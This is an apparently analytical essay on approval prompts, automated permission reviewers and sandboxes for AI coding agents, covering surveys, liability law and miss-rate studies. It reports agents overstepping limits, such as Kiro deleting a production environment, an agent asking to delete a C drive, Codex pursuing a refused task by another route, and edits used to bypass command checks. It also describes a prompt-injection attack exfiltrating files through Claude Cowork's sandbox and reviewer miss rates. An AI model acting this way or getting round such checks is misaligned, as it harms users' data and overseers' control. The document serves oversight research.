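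Some refusals of dangerous actions are recorded outside incident reports. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which its agent had gone too far. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer. The interviewee questions deletion requests and prefers to carry out justified deletions by hand. Because the disk survived, a collection of incident reports would not include this case.

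A vendor could estimate what share of dangerous commands its prompts stop by having experts examine random samples of refused and approved commands. Suppose 10% of the refused commands and 0.5% of the approved ones were dangerous. With a 97% approval rate, users would refuse three dangerous commands and approve about five in every 1,000 prompts, so they would catch about 38% of the dangerous commands. The 10% and 0.5% figures are invented, but Anthropic and OpenAI already have the records needed to find the real ones.

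### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. They received 583 survey responses in August and September 2026 and kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones.

Of these developers, 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of those 105 still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Being careful about an agent's code doesn't seem to make people much more careful about its actions. Reviewing the code can miss a harmful action, because a command can leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

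The 61% would include someone who looked closely at everything except requests to use the internet, so it is not an error rate. The share of all respondents who often approved a given kind of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and other outside services. If these habits were independent, about 80% of respondents would have at least one, even if each habit were only as common as the 21% for reading secrets. The actual share was 64%, so the habits are concentrated in some of the developers, and about a third had none.

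Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. These included destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs help by giving people something concrete to check. Careful people may also be more likely to look at diffs.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on systems that could cause physical or medical harm also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

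People who give agents more freedom probably see more go wrong, or follow the news about agents more closely. It is less likely that learning about incidents made them careless. Wu and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether people gave agents more freedom before or after learning about incidents. One of Salerno's interviewees became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. But the survey gives no reason to expect that warnings about incidents alone would make developers read prompts.

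The survey also helps explain why developers object to so much of an agent's work but refuse so few commands. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% said its approach was wrong or too complicated, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Few of these developers seem to use prompts mainly to create a record. Although 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Their employers may have wanted approvals for other reasons, which can't be determined from the survey.

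### Why repeated approval is not a stable preference

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

About three-quarters of survey respondents said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. A developer who approved every file read without checking it but thought about each deletion would have a very high approval rate and might still catch the worst mistakes. However, testers in Anthropic's covert test approved 86.4% of the clearly dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt that most people manage this.

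A third of the respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring." Another often approved requests while rushing to finish something. The same person might therefore approve a command under a deadline that they would question at another time.

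For this reason, Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as proof that someone will want the same decision in future. Some researchers are building systems that predict a user's permission decisions partly from earlier ones. If the user was tired when giving many of those earlier approvals, such a system could learn to repeat careless decisions.

Some repeated approvals reflect a considered judgment. In the survey, 57% of respondents were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they had learned to trust, and 82% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. But a developer who always lets an agent delete files in a disposable container hasn't agreed to let it do the same on a laptop that holds customer data. A standing rule based on past approvals should apply only in the conditions under which the person gave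 them.

Salerno and colleagues relied on what people remembered and chose to report, rather than following their decisions over time. Yan's experiment is more direct evidence that permission preferences are unstable, because participants often approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take on its own.

Refusals can be ambiguous as well. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but kept working on the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set. A refusal might mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this by any means", and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't let the user say which.

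### Checking one kind of evidence against another

Session logs show what people did but rarely why. Surveys collect people's reasons, but researchers usually can't check whether people behave as they say. Incident reports describe failures in detail and leave out nearly all the sessions that went well. These differences sometimes explain why the sources seem to disagree.

In the reports of damaged files, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable. But in the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, over 90% of the episodes involved no irreversible damage. Both figures could be accurate, because someone who loses a whole drive is much more likely to write about it publicly than someone who has to ask for a bug fix twice.

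In Salerno's survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, whereas the logs show interruptions in only 4.5% of turns. Both figures can be right if most developers interrupt agents occasionally, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of turns.

Developers' stated limits on sensitive data are harder to reconcile with how they configure their agents. In Salerno's survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of the computer. Yet many Claude Code users have a rule that lets the agent run any Python program without asking, including one that could read a file of passwords. These are different groups of people, so this doesn't show that anyone is breaking their own rules. Some developers may not realize how much a Python rule allows, and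 others may keep their passwords where the agent can't reach them.

A better study would combine the methods. With developers' consent, a vendor could pick a few recent approvals at random and ask the developers soon afterwards what each command did and why they allowed it. Malkin and Egelman did something similar when they surveyed people about real browser warnings. A developer who made a quick but sensible decision could probably explain it, while one who clicked without reading often could not.

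## Who is held responsible for an approved action

Suppose a developer approves an agent's command, and the command deletes a database of customer orders. The developer's company may have to compensate its customers, and its contract with the agent's vendor may stop it from recovering the money. Colleagues may blame the developer even if the company pays. Approving the command could therefore shift the blame to the developer without shifting the financial loss, or shift neither, although critics who call prompts compliance theater say that the click shifts responsibility to the user. The approval log may help an investigator work out what happened, whoever pays.

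### What the contract settles before anyone clicks

Terms of use usually put most of the risk on the user before the agent shows its first prompt. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that accepting the terms makes the user responsible for safe use, and that serious bugs are the only problems for which the provider cannot avoid responsibility. OpenAI's US terms of use from December 2024, for example, capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, someone who paid $200 a month and lost $50,000 worth of work could recover at most $2,400, whether they had approved the harmful action or turned the prompts off.

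Clicking "approve" shifts little of the loss from vendor to user, because the contract has already shifted nearly all of it. The click matters more when the two sides disagree about whether the product was at fault. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code told users that they were responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. But Anthropic treated a skipped prompt as a flaw in the product. That August, it published a security advisory about a bug, already fixed, that could let a command run without the confirmation prompt.

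That division is reasonable when a command plainly shows what it will do. It is less reasonable for `python3 setup.py`, where the user can't see what the script contains even if the prompt works as designed. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests holding the provider responsible for actions outside the user's authorization, and the user responsible for "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations". Under this rule, someone who allows a command after reading that it will erase the disk has acted knowingly, but someone who approves a script they can't see has not. The rule leaves room for dispute about someone who clicked without reading.

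A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. The customers whose orders vanished never accepted the vendor's terms, so they can still sue. In the United States and many other countries, an employer is usually liable for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, so the customers would normally sue the company rather than the developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that people who supervise agents can also face liability claims, but questions whether they could review the hundreds of decisions that agents make.

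In the European Union, a new product liability directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, and a manufacturer can't use its terms to escape liability to an injured person. It also covers lost data, but not data used for work, so it would help someone who lost family photos more than a company that lost a database. A court can reduce compensation if the victim was also at fault, so an approval click could still cost the user money.

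### Moral crumple zones

A person can be blamed for an accident even if they never pay for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines a moral crumple zone as a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, this person protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

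Elish's examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. News reports blamed operators who had shut off emergency pumps. The operators did make mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

Tesla proposed a closer parallel to an approval prompt in 2015. A self-driving car would ask the driver to approve a lane change by clicking the turn signal, and the driver would take responsibility for the maneuver the car had chosen.

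In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Uber's software failed to recognize the pedestrian, and built-in automatic braking was off in self-driving mode. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking down shortly before the crash, so she deserved some of the blame, but she had no say in how Uber designed the software or whether automatic braking was on.

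Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and both lawsuits and news reports blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. This suggests that people are more likely to be blamed if they had some warning. An approval prompt provides a warning and a record of it. After a disaster, anyone can find the command in the log and wonder how the developer missed it, though at the time it may have been the fortieth command of the afternoon and looked like all the others.

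Elish wrote about public perceptions rather than legal liability, but argued that perceptions can influence the law and that people who think they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Some users do blame themselves. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Claude Code erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website after a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks. This isn't a clear moral crumple zone, because Grigorev had chosen to let the agent make the changes by itself.

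### Rules that require a human

Laws can create moral crumple zones by requiring a person to oversee a machine. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, more than half of them proposed or enacted legislation, covering algorithms such as the risk scores that some judges see before sentencing. The policies assumed that people could catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviewed suggested that people can't do so reliably. Green argued that requiring human oversight therefore makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and gives officials and vendors someone to blame when the algorithms fail.

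In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were partly to blame, because a system that unreliable is safe only if they check every match thoroughly, but the chief had chosen to rely on their checks.

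Green also argued that better reviewers would not solve the whole problem. Even if they caught every false match, some people would still object to police using facial recognition for surveillance, and a police department could point to its reviewers to deflect the objection. That argument doesn't apply well to coding agents, since few people object to fixing bugs, but a human check can still excuse an unsafe design. A vendor could neglect to isolate its agent on the grounds that users approve every command, though OpenAI's sandbox for Codex shows that not every vendor does this.

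Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its human oversight works, and to get public approval, before using an algorithm. A company that relies on approval prompts could meet the first requirement by running a covert test.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares loose talk of a "human in the loop" in AI to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, supports human approval but warns against turning employees into "liability buffers for poorly designed systems". An employee who must approve an agent's invoices but has no time to check them is in that position.

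### Whom people blame in experiments

No published experiment seems to have tested whether clicking "allow" makes people blame a user more for what an agent does. Several have tested how people divide blame between a human and an AI system in other situations.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system, and the story didn't make clear who had caused the mistake. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system than when the teammate was human. This happened even when participants imagined being the human.

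The researchers think this happens because people see an AI system as less free to choose, so they look for a human who could have stepped in. A user who approved the action is an obvious candidate. But the experiments used imaginary cases and compared human and AI teammates. They didn't test whether approving an AI system's choice adds to the blame.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found that people blamed the AI system more when it had clearly chosen the harmful method. In the study's story, a user told an AI system to make money, and it hacked bank accounts. The table gives the average blame on a 100-point scale.

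| What the user told the AI system | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |

Someone who approves an agent's command falls between these two users, because they didn't think of the method but did see it and agree to it. Approval could add up to 37 points of blame if people treat it as similar to ordering the method, but it might add almost none if they think the user couldn't have understood the command. In another experiment, mentioning the AI system's developer made people see the user as less of a cause of the harm, but did not reduce how much they saw the AI system as a cause. A company that announces "user error" without mentioning its own design choices may therefore shift more of the blame onto the user.

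Studies of medical malpractice suggest that agreeing with a machine can protect people from blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 56% of jurors sided against the radiologist when the story didn't mention AI, and 50% did when an AI system had also missed the bleed. Nearly 75% did when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

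*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in the United States and Germany, using data from 2023 and 2024. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose of chemotherapy. When the advice matched standard care, American adults rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. When the advice departed from standard care, the doctor's choice made no meaningful difference to the ratings. German adults and German doctors gave broadly similar answers.

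These results suggest that people don't always blame someone for approving a machine's choice. But people could judge the doctor's decision against accepted medical practice, separately from its outcome. Most agent commands have no such standard, so people may judge an approval mainly by what happened next.

The experiments also show that following a procedure can protect a person from blame. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a radiologist again missed a bleed that an AI system had flagged. Nearly 75% of 282 mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before then. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. The extra reading might also catch bleeds in a real hospital,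 although the experiment didn't test this, so a critic who called it compliance theater could be wrong.

Jurors in the Brown study were also more lenient when they knew how often the AI system made mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided against the radiologist from half to a third. Telling jurors the catch rates of approval prompts might have a similar effect, because it is harder to blame one developer for approving a dangerous command if 86% of testers did the same.

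### The Kiro outage

On February 20, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had contributed to at least two AWS outages. In the main one, in mid-December, engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the same report, that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that was normally required.

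Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and that no customers had asked about it. The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that the employee had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

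The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Someone may have given the employee too much access, and Kiro may then have used that access to delete the environment. Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro chose to do so. An engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon says, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have.

Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts conflict more over the second outage. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so there does seem to have been a second incident.

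None of these accounts establishes whether Kiro showed a prompt before it deleted the environment. One senior employee told the Financial Times that in both outages engineers had let an agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed the deletion. Amazon could still cite the default prompt in Kiro's defense, because users can change what Kiro is allowed to do. An approval prompt may therefore help a vendor shift blame even when nobody saw one. A good log would show whether a prompt appeared, who approved the action or turned the prompt off, and who had set the permissions, since that person may not have been the "user".

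The engineers only partly fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. Amazon had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, so they were not entirely free to avoid it. But Amazon didn't name them, none of these reports mentions any punishment, and the company bore the consequences of its own outage. Amazon also began to require peer review for access to production systems. Organizations often add safeguards against their employees' mistakes, so this requirement can be consistent with the claim of user error, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile. The requirement does show that Amazon didn't think telling engineers to be more careful would be enough.

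Amazon gave a similar explanation in March for the one outage of its shopping business that it said involved AI. It accepted part of the blame, saying its systems had let a "user error" do more damage than it should have. Nolan cites a CNBC report that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about that outage and others. The deletion could have been a cover-up or a correction. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, but other reports said it had introduced such reviews.

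### How the law identifies token review

US courts have often accepted a company's procedures as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether they worked. What the human reviewer did matters more under European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on each decision.

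Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, a review counts as human involvement in a decision only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had been involved in the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

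These rules protect the person affected by a decision, not the employee who approves it. They could apply to an agent that rejects job applicants, but deleting a database is not usually a decision about a person.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by also covering how developers design a system. People who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum catch rate, and it doesn't treat most coding agents as high-risk.

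These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the Act, accepts that human oversight is necessary but argues that the law makes doubtful assumptions about people's judgment and access to information.

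Regulators will need evidence of how reviewers behave. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in government, suggests random audits to find officials who approve recommendations too quickly to have checked them. It would also count never overriding the system as a sign of token review, and require written reasons for the most important decisions.

Fast approvals are better evidence of careless review than a lack of refusals, because nobody can read a long script in two seconds. A lack of refusals proves much less when bad actions are rare. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer who sees 200 requests has about an 82% chance of refusing none of them. Written reasons are useful only if they refer to something specific in the case, since a reviewer can paste the same sentence every time.

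A more direct test would be to plant some bad requests. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that rules require a "demonstrated ability to override the system", rather than just the presence of a reviewer. Reviewers could demonstrate that ability by rejecting the planted requests.

### When responsibility makes people more careful

The best argument for naming an approver is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. Some experimental evidence supports this. In "Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers work with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Volunteers who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much. A developer who has to explain some of their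 approvals to a colleague might also read the prompts more carefully.

But an approver may feel less responsible for a choice that a machine has already narrowed down. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, an AI system offered them six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and they could reject everything it offered. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People who were offered only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did.

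An approval prompt offers much the same choice between one action and none. If the result carries over, prompts may leave users feeling less responsible while other people hold them more responsible. But people with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so an agent that offered a real alternative might avoid the problem.

Feeling responsible didn't make the participants more accurate. Those with only one option made the best decisions, because the AI system had removed the unsafe options. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether the law should require a human when the human adds nothing to safety.

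An approver also has to be able to recognize the danger. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents fail the people who delegate work to them. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. These are opinions rather than test results, but they suggest that showing approvers examples of real failures might help more than reminding them that they are accountable.

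A simple calculation shows why responsibility alone isn't enough. Let *p* be the chance that an action is dangerous, and *g* how much reading the prompt raises the chance of catching a dangerous action. Let *S* be the loss that the approver would personally suffer, and *k* the cost of the time spent reading. Reading is worthwhile for the approver only if

*pgS* > *k*.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading each approval prompt takes 30 seconds of a developer's time, worth $0.50. If reading raises the chance of catching a dangerous action by 50 percentage points, it is worthwhile when the developer stands to lose more than $1,000 from such an action. If the prompt is so uninformative that reading raises the chance by only five points, the threshold rises to $10,000.

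If the prompt shows nothing useful, no penalty makes reading it worthwhile. A heavy penalty would only encourage the developer to refuse harmless actions or stop using the agent. Doctors face a similar incentive. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, told Penn State that the fear of disagreeing with AI and being wrong leads to more follow-up tests, which cost money and worry patients.

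Holding approvers responsible is most likely to make them more careful when they see few requests, understand what each action will do, have time to act and can refuse without trouble from their managers. The Social Science Research Council, announcing a discussion of a primer by Passi and Singh (2026) in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describes approval prompts and pause buttons as safeguards that work only if users can recognize a mistake and intervene before its effects spread. The primer draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and makes recommendations for people who build and deploy agents.

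Amazon's peer review for production access could meet these conditions if the reviewer knows the system and has time to check the change. A developer who is reviewing the fortieth command of the afternoon while doing another task usually doesn't meet them. Holding that developer responsible may satisfy an auditor, but it gives the company less reason to improve the prompt or limit what the agent can delete.

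## Whether the replacements for prompts pass the same tests

People who call approval prompts theater usually want to replace them with automated review, sandboxes, or fewer, larger approvals, such as approving a plan. Evidence that prompts work badly doesn't show that any of these works better, and some critics sell an alternative.

### Who gains from the theater label

An approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous actions get through. WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, calls Claude Code's prompts "a speed bump with a logging function" because users approve 93% of them. By that reasoning, OpenAI's automated reviewer would be even worse, since Trębacz and colleagues report that it approves about 99% of the requests it reviews.

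Anthropic also gains when people stop answering prompts. It reports that business customers who use automated review propose about 25% more code changes, and that the feature makes it practical to leave its models running for hours. An agent that runs longer uses more of what Anthropic sells. This is a reason to ask for evidence about the replacement that is as good as the evidence about prompts, though it doesn't make the company's criticism of prompts wrong.

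### What automated review misses

Claude Code's automated review doesn't check file reads or edits to project files. A model reviews most other actions, including shell commands, based on the user's messages and the agent's actions. The model isn't given the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also isn't given the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker may have planted instructions.

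Developers have published several miss rates for automated review, and outside researchers have tested it on deliberately vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| Source | Actions the reviewer should have blocked | Share missed |
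|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Overreach after vague requests | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Overreach after vague requests | Claude Code 54%, Qwen Code 80%, Codex 93% |

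The 17% figure represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, so it can't show whether the model catches what people overlook. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

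The same version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It runs a fast check, then a slower one that rechecks whatever the first one flags. The fast check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

The fall from 12% to 7% comes from tests by Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety. Anthropic strengthened the review after Apollo showed it some of the synthetic attacks that had succeeded, so part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had already seen. The improvement also seems to extend to new attacks. On a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. The 7% also can't be compared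 with the 17% figure, because the samples differ.

The much higher rates for vague requests measure something else. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 actions that the answer key didn't allow, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A colleague answering the prompt would probably have missed many of these too, though the user might have caught them. Ji and colleagues likewise say that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

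But people do give agents vague requests, and the reviewers did little better than chance on them. They also blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted actions, and Yang and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the reviewers could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

Automated review also leaves a gap that prompts used to cover. Claude Code used to ask the user before every file edit by default, but under automated review neither a person nor a model checks edits inside the project. Anthropic reasons that people can review those edits later in the project's version history. Ji and colleagues found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits of this kind, and that agents often used them to get the same result as a command. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for its version, similarly warns that the reviewer checks an action only when the agent requests permission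 to cross a boundary.

### Whether automated review reduces harm

The best published evidence about harm in real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. By those grades, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The rate was lower with automated review at every level of severity.

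These are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety system may flag one kind more readily than the other. Suppose there were 10,000 manual and 10,000 automated sessions, and 63 of each involved serious harm, all of which the system flagged. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

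Users also chose their own mode. Automated review was still a research preview, according to Anthropic, so its users were early adopters. Manual approval would look worse than it is if people kept it for their most dangerous work, and automated review would look worse than it is if people let those sessions run longer, with more chances for something to go wrong. The grader may also have missed some of the same problems as the reviewing model.

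Browser makers deal with these problems by randomly assigning users to different warnings. Anthropic could have similarly delayed the new default in August for a random sample of accounts, then compared the damage across all sessions between those accounts and the rest.

### Whether people can state their intent earlier

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues defended human approval, arguing that no model can recover intentions the user never stated. They also cited industry practice. None of the 21 agent systems they examined as of April 2026 used a model to check actions against the user's intent.

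Their count is now out of date. It also seems to have left out Anthropic's automated review, which Anthropic had already released as an optional preview on March 24. OpenAI released its version in late April, and Anthropic made automated review the default in August. If the popularity of human approval was evidence for it, as Wang and colleagues argued, that evidence is now weaker.

The evidence better supports their argument about missing information. When Yang and colleagues gave the recorded actions to stronger models, the reviewers for Codex and Qwen Code missed just as many. Claude Code's reviewer missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts in the second stage, and Claude Code blocks the action when that happens. Adding a sentence to each request about what the agent could touch and who owned it reduced miss rates on the same actions from 67–92% to 8–26%.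 The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions.

This suggests that the user must supply the missing facts, but can do so before the agent starts. Wang and colleagues propose that software look for ambiguities in a task and ask the user about them during planning. This may prevent overreach as well as help reviewers catch it. When Yang and colleagues included the extra sentence from the start, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in any of 128 tasks.

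But those sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while real users will leave things out. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules in advance usually chose "ask", which only postponed the decision.

Reviewing a plan is a natural time for users to state their limits. They already reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, though probably often for reasons other than danger. But a step such as "install the project" tells them even less than the command itself would. Approving a whole plan may also make the reviewing model more likely to mistake approval of a broad goal for approval of any way of reaching it. Researchers could covertly plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many users notice it, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

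Hiding what the agent has read helps protect the reviewing model from planted instructions, but it also gives the model less information about what it is approving. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result hidden from the reviewer. Yang and colleagues tested several models with the limits clearly stated and found that the models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without those earlier results and 4% with them.

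### What sandboxes stop and what they cost

A sandbox blocks an agent's access to certain files or to the network, so its protection doesn't depend on detecting dangerous commands or working out what the user wants. It works as well on the thousandth command as on the first. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%. The company also published the sandbox's code, so outsiders can inspect it.

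*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, all running the same model, on programming tasks that contained planted attacks. Cutting off the network reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the agents' success rate on their legitimate tasks fell by 24.5 percentage points. Preventing the agents from making lasting changes reduced successful attacks from 8.3% to 0.8%, but legitimate task success fell by 34 points.

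Zhu and colleagues found that turning on automatic approval without adding another safeguard raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%. They compared software settings rather than people's judgment, so the 29.2% figure doesn't show how many attacks a tired user would stop.

Users may turn off a sandbox that gets in the way of their work, or never turn it on. Zhu and colleagues examined 40 coding agents and found that about half of the security features they could confirm were off by default. Wang and colleagues add that the limits tend to loosen over time, because each "always allow" gives the agent more access and few products help users revoke it. They say Replit's agent was able to delete a production database in July 2025 because its sandbox allowed changes to live data during development work.

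Sandboxes can also fail while working as designed. Someone outside Anthropic reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, send a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox let the files through because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to function. Anthropic has since blocked requests that use someone else's credentials. The sandbox also keeps out the software that companies use to monitor their computers, so administrators have to rely on logs they retrieve afterwards.

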